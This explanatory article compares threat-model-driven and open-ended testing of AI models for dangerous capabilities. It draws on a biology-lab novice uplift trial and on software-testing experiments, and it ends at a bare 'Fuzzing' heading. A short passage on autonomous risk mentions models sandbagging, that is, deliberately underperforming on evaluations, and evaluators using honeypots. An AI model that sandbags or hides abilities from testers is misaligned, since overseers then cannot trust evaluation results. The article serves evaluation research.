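# Threat-model-driven assessment and open-ended capability discovery in AI safety testing

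## What the two approaches are and what each can show

Threat-model-driven assessment and open-ended capability discovery are two ways of testing an AI model for abilities that could do serious harm. In threat-model-driven assessment, testers start with a specific account of how the harm could happen and design tests to fit it. Testers doing open-ended discovery probe the model broadly, looking for abilities and behaviours that nobody thought to list. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers use both, though not equally.

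A general-purpose model learns its abilities from a very large body of data rather than having each one designed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that even developers often cannot predict which new capabilities a model will acquire. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These policies set out which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The tests mostly cover a short list of risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies the common ones as help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

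### Terms

Threat-model-driven assessment is testing whose tasks and pass marks follow from a threat model, which is a specified account of how harm could come about: who or what acts, by which steps, and with what result. For example, a criminal group with ordinary programming skills might use an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, write working attack code with its help, and lock the patient records until the hospital pays. A tester can base a test on each step, such as giving the model software with a known flaw to see whether it finds the flaw, then asking for code that exploits it. "Criminals might misuse AI" is too vague to be a threat model because it has no steps to test. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this as the current workflow: evaluators assess the routes by which the system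 could cause harm, then design proxy tasks, which are stand-ins for the harmful act that a tester can safely run.

Exploratory assessment, or open-ended testing, has no fixed list of target harms. The tester tries something and uses the result to decide what to try next. A car's annual roadworthiness inspection is an everyday example of threat-model-driven assessment. The inspector measures the brakes, lights and tyre tread against set limits, because worn brakes and bald tyres are known to cause fatal crashes. A mechanic who drives the same car for half an hour and follows up whatever seems odd is doing open-ended testing.

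Either kind of test can look for a capability, which is what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it well, or for a propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers them in separate instalments, one on whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended and the other on what it can enable someone, or itself, to do. The two results can differ. An obedient model is dangerous if it writes good attack code for anyone who asks, while a weak model that deletes files to cover up its mistakes has a harmful propensity but little capability.

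Red teaming means that people or programs deliberately search a system for harmful abilities or weaknesses. It can be part of either approach, since a red team can work inside one domain or explore freely. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the tools they already had. A null result means a test found nothing, and its value depends on how likely the test was to detect the ability or weakness if it existed.

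### A scale with two ends

Most real tests fall between the two approaches. The most structured tests give the tester a list of harms, with steps and a pass mark for each. Looser tests specify only domains, for example by asking a chemist to look for problems in chemistry and leaving the rest to her. Tests that use a seed instruction are looser still. A seed instruction is a short written prompt that tells an automated auditor (usually another AI model, which converses with the one under test) what kind of situation to explore, such as a user who wants help hiding an error from a customer. The most open-ended tests give the tester time with the model and no prompt.

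Even in the most open-ended testing, testers have an implicit list of harms in mind, so a team of security engineers will mostly find security problems. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's make-up, its instructions and the tools the model can use during the exercise can all change which risks it covers, and that researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reproducible results. As testing becomes more open-ended, it also loses the record of what was covered when no problems were found. Readers can see what a team tried if it worked from a list of harms, but after free probing they know only what it found and have to guess what else it tried.

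### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a model has ten dangerous abilities, and the developer's list names seven of them. Targeted tests detect a listed ability 90% of the time and never detect an unlisted one. Undirected probing detects each of the ten abilities 30% of the time, whether or not it is listed.

| Expected finds | Targeted tests | Undirected probing |
|---|---|---|
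| Among the 7 listed abilities | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Among the 3 unlisted abilities | 0 | 0.9 |
| All 10 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

Targeted testing finds more than twice as many abilities as undirected probing. If a team does both, and the two efforts succeed or fail independently, it should expect to find about 7.4 abilities, 1.1 more than with targeted tests alone. Unlisted abilities account for 0.9 of that gain. Undirected probing has roughly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the three unlisted abilities (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66).

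Which approach finds more depends on how many of the ten abilities the list names. If it named only three, targeted tests would find 2.7, fewer than undirected probing. If it named four, targeted tests would find 3.6 and again be ahead. Nobody running a real assessment knows what fraction of the abilities their list covers, because that would require already knowing all of them.

### What finding nothing means

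Now take a single listed ability, and suppose that before any testing there is a 20% chance that the model has it. Suppose also that the tests never raise a false alarm. If a test detects the ability with probability d when it is present, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model has it even though the test found nothing:

0.2 × (1 − d) / [0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8]

For the targeted test, d is 0.9, and the probability after a null result is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. For undirected probing, d is 0.3, and the probability is 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15%. The targeted null result cuts the probability to about an eighth of its starting value, while the exploratory one cuts it by only a quarter. Matching one targeted null result would take six or seven independent exploratory rounds, all finding nothing, and rounds run by the same testers with the same habits are not independent.

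For an unlisted ability the order reverses, because a null result from targeted testing leaves the 20% unchanged, while one from exploratory testing still lowers it to 15%.

Suppose there are ten candidate abilities, each with a 20% chance of being present, and seven of them are on the list. Before testing, the expected number present is two. It falls to about 0.77 if a targeted round finds nothing, and to about 1.49 if an exploratory round finds nothing. The targeted result is more reassuring overall, but 0.6 of the remaining 0.77 comes from the three abilities off the list, and further targeted testing cannot reduce that part.

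The weak point in this arithmetic is the 90%. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a successful test shows a model can do at least that much, but a failed test sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. Their main example is the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common class of software flaw. Google researchers then gave the same model better supporting software in Project Naptime, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A developer who took the first figure to mean that the model lacked this capability would have been badly wrong, even though the capability was already on the list.

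If the true detection rate in the invented example were 50% instead of 90%, the clean targeted test would leave an 11% chance, not 2.4%. Errors like this tend to understate risk, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased toward underestimating worst-case risks. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations give no strong evidence of absence is stronger than the mathematics supports, because a null result from a test with a known, high detection rate is strong evidence of absence. Their underlying objection is that nobody knows the rate. Software testers have worked for decades on estimating what a search has missed, and AI testers would need similar methods.

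### Out-searching the attacker

Barnett and Thiergart also work out what would make a null result good enough evidence about misuse, where a person turns the model to harmful ends. The usual inference, that attackers cannot carry out a harmful plan with the model's help if evaluators cannot, holds only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses.

A developer can give evaluators access that outsiders normally lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune it (train it further) on the dangerous task. This advantage lasts only while the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, private. If the developer publishes or loses them, attackers are on essentially the same footing as evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may well not match a state,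 whose abilities are secret. They accept that the condition could hold in principle, but think it extremely likely that today's evaluations miss important routes to harm.

The argument is a problem for both approaches. Attackers are not limited to the developer's list, so a perfect score against seven listed abilities still leaves them the other three. An exploratory team with a few weeks has to search more thoroughly than everyone who will use the model after release. *The Singapore Consensus* cites one competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI products. Bypassing a guardrail does not show that the model has a dangerous capability, but the number gives an idea of how much searching a crowd can do.

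A partial reply, some of which Barnett and Thiergart make themselves, is that sophisticated attackers may not bother with a model that is no better than their own staff, unless it lets them automate an attack at a scale they could not otherwise manage. For some models, then, evaluators may mostly need to outdo amateur attackers.

The reply does not help when the worry is that the model will act on its own. The evaluators' opponent is then the model itself, which might use abilities they failed to draw out, or might sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability on a test. Fine-tuning can force out an ability when trainers have examples of it, but they have no examples of an attack that nobody has discovered. Testers can also set up honeypots, which are staged situations where the model could misbehave and apparently not be caught. Honeypots can expose bad propensities, but a model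 that behaves well in them may still have bad propensities.

### The case for each

One reason to start from threat models is that testers have limited money and time. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues this by analogy with computer security, where red teams model the goals, resources and techniques of particular adversaries. It says AI poses too many risks for the resources available, so testers should rank the risks by what real attackers would plausibly do. Christopher Painter, in a talk titled *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, adds that arguments about AI safety without a particular threat model tend to become disagreements between intuitions about how fast the technology will move.

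A threat model also makes a positive result easier to interpret. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) fairly criticises current red teaming for stopping once harmful content appears and rarely checking what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. A tester can then report an alarming transcript without knowing whether the model provided any uplift. A threat model requires that comparison because it specifies a person and the tools they already have.

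*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers fund extensive, open-ended red teaming, by their own staff and by outsiders, to find risk factors that earlier threat modelling missed. It gives the example of long context, which lets an AI model take in a great deal of text at once. A threat model for biological weapons might rest on the assumption that the danger lies in what the AI model learned during training. With a long context, the AI model can also pick up dangerous knowledge from documents a user supplies, so the threat model needs revising.

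Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite a warning that risk taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives a small example of successful probing, in which testers found the speech version of GPT-4o unintentionally imitating the user's voice. Yet Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed twelve frameworks and scored most near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

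The arguments for threat-model-driven assessment and open-ended discovery conflict less than they appear to. Threat models help evaluators spend limited effort well and interpret the results, while open-ended discovery can find dangers missing from a list of known threats. Supporters of the two approaches could still disagree about how much serious danger the list misses, but neither side has an estimate. Campos and colleagues propose that developers start with known risks from the literature, add those found through open-ended red teaming, and build step-by-step harm scenarios from both. This is a hybrid pipeline, in which exploratory findings become repeatable tests or threat models guide the exploration.

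### Three senses of "unanticipated"

People who argue for open probing often say that it catches the unanticipated, and the word covers three situations that call for different remedies.

The first is a risk that nobody has imagined, which is an unknown unknown in the strict sense. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genomic data might spot biological threats that human experts miss. A literature survey would not identify such a risk, so it can be found only by exploration or by waiting for the harm to occur.

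The second is a risk that somebody has already thought of but the assessors left off their list. Reading about such a risk takes much less work than discovering it by red teaming. Campos and colleagues propose that developers work through published catalogues of AI risks and drop an entry only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model in question, with the reason in writing.

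The third is a listed risk that the team did not test for in that run. For example, a company might test a major release for cyber capability but skip the test for a minor update that turns out to be much better at writing attack code. Exploration might happen to catch this, but the problem is the testing schedule.

Whether a failure counts as poor testing or a new discovery can depend on how finely a team divides its list of threats. In the long-context example, biological weapons were on everybody's list, but the route to them was missing from the threat model. A team that lists domains would call that a failure to test properly, while a team that lists routes would call it a new discovery. Readers can seldom tell which it was from company accounts. The summary of OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) includes the sentence "No fixed evaluation suite can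 anticipate every behavior", and reports new failures that the company's existing tests had not caught. That description applies equally to a behaviour nobody had thought of and to one that researchers had discussed for years but no one at the company had written a test for.

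## A test built from one harm story: AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

Help with biological weapons is one of the few risks that most developers test for, so these tests are a fair sample of what threat-model-driven assessment can do. The largest public trial of its kind took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. A research non-profit recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to learn skills needed to build a virus. Half of them had help from large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the group with AI was no more likely to complete the work.

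### From threat model to test

The threat model concerns someone with no training in biology who wants to start an epidemic. The genetic sequences of many viruses are public, but turning a sequence into a working virus takes laboratory skills that people usually learn over years from someone who already has them. In this scenario, an AI model replaces the teacher, explaining each procedure and suggesting changes when an attempt fails, until the person can do the work alone.

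Each part of the harm story determines part of the test's design. The actor is a novice, so the participants must be novices. The danger is whatever the AI adds to what a novice could already do, so the test needs a second group working with ordinary web resources. Producing a virus requires every laboratory step to work, so the measure is how many people complete the whole sequence. The researchers chose to test hands-on skill rather than another obstacle, such as obtaining materials.

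Developers commonly derive their tests from threat scenarios in the same way. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, divides these assessments into three kinds.

- **Relative capability assessment** compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer concludes that it is no more dangerous. This takes days and relies mostly on automated tests, but it cannot clear a model that outscores every earlier one and may be near a dangerous threshold.
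- **Bottleneck assessment** starts from a step that experts believe stops most people from causing the harm, and checks whether the AI model removes it. The pass mark is often the performance of a human expert. The work takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If the experts have picked the wrong step, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in some other way.
- **Threat simulation assessment** acts out a large part of the scenario from end to end, with and without the AI model, and measures the difference. It depends less on having picked the right bottleneck. It is also the slowest and most expensive of the three, and the Forum doubts that developers could run one for every model.

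Developers usually start with the quick comparison and move to a more demanding assessment when they cannot rule out danger. In biology they had reached that point by 2025. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to Luca Righetti, who helped to run the Cambridge trial and wrote about it in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Developers could no longer cite low scores as evidence of safety, but high scores did not show that a beginner could use the advice in a laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had included ten people or fewer.

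The Frontier Model Forum's example of a threat simulation is a study in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps with and without a model. The Cambridge trial began two months after the Forum published that description. The Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. The trial falls between the second and third kinds, because it simulates only the laboratory part of the scenario and assumes that this is where novices get stuck.

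### The tasks and the comparison

Hong and colleagues divided the work into five tasks. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus, and measure a quantity of genetic material. Growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus formed the core sequence. The virus was harmless, and the researchers deliberately used unrelated materials in different tasks, so nobody who finished them had made anything dangerous or followed a complete recipe.

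Participants received safety training, a fully equipped laboratory and an objective for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out which procedure to follow and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked.

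Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Some details changed later, including the pass mark for producing the virus, which the researchers lowered fivefold after the trial because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original one. They made this change before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group, so they could not have used it to steer the result.

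### What the figures mean

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, meaning that people with AI were about a fifth less likely to finish. Because only nine people finished, this ratio is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or raising them to about two and a half times what they were. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

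The researchers tested only whether AI helped, and got a P value of 0.759. If AI made no difference, a result at least this good for the AI group would occur by chance about three times in four. Researchers usually claim an effect only when that probability is below one in twenty.

The trial was much harder for the participants than its designers had expected. The size of the groups depended on estimates of how many people would succeed, and for two of the three core tasks these were far too high:

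| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Observed, internet only | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, explains why the main measure was affected most. Participants had to complete all three core tasks to succeed, so low success rates on single tasks become a very low rate for the whole sequence, and one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The designers had expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, but that was the only one of the five tasks on which the AI group did worse.

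The AI group did better on the other four tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all 153 participants. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, this difference was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the other group. That result deserves limited weight because Hong and colleagues did not use a stricter significance threshold to account for testing several tasks. If AI had no effect on any of four independent tasks, at least one would still show a significant difference at the 5% level about 19% of the time.

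The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so a few extra people who get started can put their group ahead at many steps in a row. Still, the researchers estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

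The figure people quote most often alongside the null result is 1.42. Because so few participants finished, the researchers ran an analysis they had not planned in advance. They fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, so that results on one task informed the estimates for the others, and allowed for differences in skill between participants. The model predicted that, on a new task of the same general sort, a novice with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed as a novice with the internet alone. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed with AI.

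The 95% credible interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is in that range and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1. (The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the main result by coincidence.) The range includes no effect and even somewhat worse performance with AI help, but makes a fivefold or tenfold effect on a typical task unlikely. The prediction depends on the five tasks being a reasonable sample of laboratory work, which is a strong assumption. Multiplying 1.42 by itself three times would not give the effect on the core sequence, which the researchers estimate at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

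### How much the null result is worth

Hong and colleagues calculated their trial's chance of detecting an effect, using the success rate observed in the internet-only group. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. For a doubling of the odds, this targeted trial was barely more sensitive than the undirected probing in the earlier worked example.

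Readers can at least see how weak the test was, because the researchers had a control group, a measure fixed in advance and a known number of participants. That partly addresses Barnett and Thiergart's objection about unknown detection rates. An expert who spends a week looking for problems and finds none has no comparable figure to show how weak the search was.

The calculation accounts only for chance in a small sample, not for the possibility that participants got less out of the AI models than a determined person would. Everyone had four hours of general training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and some hardly used the models at all. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so extra effort alone may not have changed much.

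There is disagreement about why the AI group did so poorly. One explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by doing or watching rather than reading. Someone may have a perfect written procedure and still contaminate the cells. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports evidence for this second explanation. RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found it by reanalysing the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for the DNA task.

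The notebooks showed that many participants had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for that task, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. In the original data, most of the failures had seemed to happen at the bench, because 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials. People can choose materials entirely on a computer, which is where an AI model should be most useful.

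The 41% may overestimate how well the others would have done at the bench, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that they cannot know whether the rest would have failed anyway. But their finding affects how long the null result stays useful. If novices mainly lacked tacit knowledge, better chatbots might not help them much for some time, but if they mainly received wrong answers, the result is out of date as soon as the answers improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. However, this is evidence about the models' advice, not about how novices perform with it, and they still describe a trial of newer models with novices as a future study.

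Forecasters found the result mildly reassuring. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

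The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median moved from 0.3% to 0.2%. The same people said that if a future trial found 25% of novices succeeding with AI against 5% without, they would put the chance at about 0.7%. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their estimate, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. These are opinions about very small probabilities, but they are a rare attempt to estimate how much a test result should change people's estimates of risk.

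### The same worry, tested on a screen

Another group of researchers had much the same worry but got nearly the opposite result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compares novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. The participants worked on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scale Labs, one of the organisations involved, reports that novices with AI beat trained experts on several of the benchmarks.

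Both results can be right, since the studies measured different things. The screen-based study is more relevant, and its result worrying, if an attacker's main obstacle is finding and understanding technical information, while the Cambridge trial is more relevant and somewhat reassuring if the main obstacle is skilled handwork. Experts have to judge which obstacle matters more before anyone can infer much about risk from either result. Their record here is not encouraging, since the virologists' forecasts for the laboratory trial were the least accurate.

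### What the trial could not detect

The trial could not show whether AI would help with anything outside its five tasks. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. An AI model that was useless at the bench but good at helping a group to plan, recruit or raise money would have produced the same null result. These omissions also made the scenario easier than real life, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find. The scenario was harder than real life in other ways, because participants could not ask questions on internet forums or by email and had only eight weeks, less time than a determined attacker would have. Nobody has worked out which set of differences matters more. Righetti's METR post concludes that trials like this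 may under- or overestimate the real effect.

The test's most serious omission is expert users. AI may help a trained biologist with one missing skill long before it can guide a beginner through a whole procedure, because the biologist knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Past attackers often had scientific training. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If AI helps experts first, a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will notice the danger late.

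The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one American in a million would kill on a huge scale given the means. That is about 300 people in the country, but only 0.2 among some 200,000 holders of biology doctorates. This calculation assumes that willingness to kill is unrelated to training, and it leaves out how much more damage an expert could do per attempt. It shows why a developer might care about novices, but gives no reason to test only them. Trials with experts are much harder to run. Righetti points out that experts are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and work closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight.

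The other difficulty is that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while the trial took eight weeks, after more than a year of preparation by a team of four. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to leading biology benchmarks, so Righetti regards the shortage of people able to run such trials as a bigger constraint than money.

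He proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether developers can trust the quick benchmarks they use for each release between trials. This only works if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A company can do that if it serves its model over the internet, but not if it has published the model's weights, because it cannot recall them.

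## Scripted testing, exploratory testing and fuzzing in software

Software testers had to choose between scripted tests and open-ended searching long before AI developers did. Their evidence is better in one respect, because a researcher can plant known bugs in a program and count how many each method finds. Three experiments have done this with the same text editor. Software testers have also built tools that search for bugs automatically and found ways to estimate how much these searches miss.

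### Two ways to test a program by hand

In scripted testing, someone writes test cases from a program's requirements before testing begins. Each case lists the steps, the input and the expected result. In a case for a text editor, the tester might open a certain file, search for a word that occurs three times, and check that the editor highlights three matches. The requirements have the same role as a threat model in AI testing.

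*Exploratory Testing Explained* (James Bach, 2003) defines exploratory testing as "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution", so the tester writes no cases in advance. A tester who sees a search box freeze on a long word might try a longer one, then one with accents, and then check whether the replace box freezes too. Bach compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where nobody plans the order of the pieces before seeing them. He places all testing on a scale from fully scripted to fully improvised and thinks most projects need a mixture.

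Cem Kaner, who helped to establish the term "exploratory testing" in the 1980s, is much more critical of scripts. *The Nature of Exploratory Testing* (Kaner, 2006) argues that a script specifies the steps, the expected results and the comparisons to make, "and thus, the bugs the tester should miss". People also tend to write scripts early, when they know least about how the program might fail. Kaner accepts that scripts suit a factory, where known faults recur and inspectors check every item for them. But a software bug is a design fault that appears in every copy, so he thinks testers should spend their time looking for new bugs.

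That argument is weaker for a program that changes every week, because a repair can bring back an old bug and a repeated test will catch it. James Bach accepts that some tests must run identically each time to serve as a benchmark, and that some clients need a formal record. He also says exploration loses its power when feedback is slow or expensive. The Cambridge laboratory trial was an extreme case because its result took eight weeks, so nobody could quickly use one attempt to design a better one.

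### Do scripts find more bugs?

Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius ran the first controlled comparison of scripted and exploratory testing in 2007, with 79 software engineering students in Helsinki. The researchers planted 25 bugs in one set of features of jEdit, a free text editor, and 24 in another, on top of the bugs it already had. Each student tested one set with cases they had written beforehand and explored the other, spending 90 minutes on each. The students found slightly more bugs by exploring, but the difference was not statistically significant. Writing the test cases had taken them another seven hours on average.

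Many students complained that they had run out of time, which might have put scripted testing at a disadvantage. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013) therefore repeated the experiment in *Are Test Cases Needed?* with 51 students from a later year, a smaller set of features and no time limit. Scripted testing did slightly better, but the difference was again not significant.

In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) used the same editor and one of the same sets of planted bugs. They recruited 46 students and 24 professionals and assigned half of the participants to each method. Everyone had 90 minutes, and the scripted group had to write its test cases within that time. The exploratory group found more than four times as many bugs as the scripted group.

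| | Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius | Itkonen and Mäntylä | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs per person, exploring | 7.04 | 5.47 | 8.34 |
| Bugs per person, with scripts | 6.37 | 6.06 | 1.83 |
| Hours per person, exploring | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Hours per person, with scripts | 8.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| P value for the difference in bugs | 0.088 | 0.093 | below 0.001 |

The disagreement is mostly about whether to count the time spent writing scripts. In the two Finnish studies, students spent between 73% and 82% of their scripted testing hours on that work. If the scripted group in the third experiment divided its time the same way, it had only 16 to 25 minutes to run its tests. At the rate the 2007 students found bugs with scripts, that is enough time to find one or two, close to the 1.83 the group actually found. This calculation is rough because Afzal and colleagues do not report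 how the scripted group divided its time. But it suggests that the three experiments are consistent, and that scripted and exploratory testing find about as many bugs per hour of running tests, but scripts take a long time to write.

In the replication, rerunning the scripts by hand would never recover the 14 hours spent writing them, because running the finished scripts took 5.35 hours and exploring took 4.58. If a computer ran the scripts with almost no human effort, scripted testing would take less of the testers' time than exploring by the fourth round, leaving aside the work of automating the scripts. AI developers are in this position with automated benchmarks, which they can rerun on every new model. A rerun is less likely to find anything new, as James Bach points out, but it allows a fair comparison between versions.

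The experiments have other weaknesses. In the replication, 48 of the 51 students did the scripted testing first, so they had practised on the editor before they began exploring. The students also reported their own hours, and the number of bugs they found counted toward their grades. Afzal and colleagues kept only about the top two-thirds of their student class, which probably made both groups look more capable than ordinary novices.

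None of the three studies can settle whether exploration finds problems that a list would miss. The explorers had a list of features to cover and used the same basic techniques as the scripted testers, so both groups were looking in the same places. In the Finnish studies, the two methods found bugs of similar types and severity. Afzal and colleagues, however, found a difference in the hardest bugs, those that appear only when three or more conditions coincide. The explorers found 30 of these and the scripted testers found two. But the scripted testers found so few bugs overall that the comparison is weak evidence of what they would have caught with more time.

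In both Finnish studies, students thought they had covered the program better with scripts, although they did not find significantly more bugs that way. They also filed more false reports when using scripts, meaning duplicates, reports nobody could understand and bugs that did not exist. In the replication, these made up 27.7% of reports from scripted testing and 22.6% from exploratory testing. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that people following a script notice each mismatch with the document and stop thinking about what the program is doing. Afzal and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in false reports.

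The number of testers seems to matter more than the method. The features in the replication had 48 known bugs, split between two sets, so each student had about 24 to find with each method and found roughly a quarter of them. Together, the students found 40 of the 48 by exploring and 44 with scripts. Students who explored for longer did not find more bugs (the correlation was 0.03), which suggests that one explorer soon runs out of ideas. Both papers cite a 2004 review by Natalia Juristo and colleagues, which concluded that combining several testers finds more faults than combining several techniques. This is a reason for AI developers to spend a red-teaming budget on more people with different backgrounds before paying the same people for longer.

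Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that exploratory testing has its biggest advantage when time is very short. They cite a project in which 14 testers, mainly end users with two days of training, had two days to test a finished web publishing system. The testers reported about 150 bugs, and the developers needed three months to fix the worst 65. The project had no scripted group for comparison, but a developer with a few days before a release is similarly short of time.

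### Making exploration accountable

Exploration tends to leave a poor record. Students in the replication complained that taking notes interrupted their testing and that they sometimes did not know where to go next. Jonathan Bach, James's brother, had the same trouble from the manager's side. He led an exploratory team for a demanding client, and when he asked what people had done that day some gave him detailed notes while others more or less replied that they had tested stuff. Bach (2000), in *Session-Based Test Management*, describes the routine that the brothers devised:

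1. The manager or tester writes a **charter**, a mission of a sentence or two. One example asks the tester to analyse the View menu of a map program and report on areas of potential risk.
2. The tester works for a **session** of about 90 minutes, without email, meetings or phone calls. Anyone who comes across an important problem outside the charter may pursue it, but has to record how much of the session went on this.
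3. The tester fills in a **session sheet** with the charter, the areas covered, notes, bugs and unanswered questions. It also shows how the time divided between testing, investigating bugs and setting up. A program checks the sheets and adds up the figures.
4. The manager holds a **debrief**, going through the sheet with the tester to establish what happened, what got in the way and what still needs doing.

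The routine turns exploration into units that a manager can count. Jonathan Bach gives the example of a team with time for about 200 sessions in the four weeks before release. If the product has 25 main areas and the developers produce two new versions a week, the team has time for one session per area per version. A client who wants more testing of one area can see what the team would have to drop. Bach also found from the figures that his own testers spent only about a third of their time in sessions and completed two a day, when he had expected three.

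A charter directs a human tester much as a seed instruction directs an automated auditor. Session sheets provide a record that free probing of AI models often lacks, but they show only effort. Ten sessions on the View menu that find no bugs are more reassuring than one, but the sheets cannot show how likely a session was to catch an existing bug. Jonathan Bach also warns that a persuasive tester could mislead the manager. When his team tried dropping the debriefs, the sheets became poor and the figures meaningless, so the method relies on a manager who has time for debriefs.

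### Fuzzing

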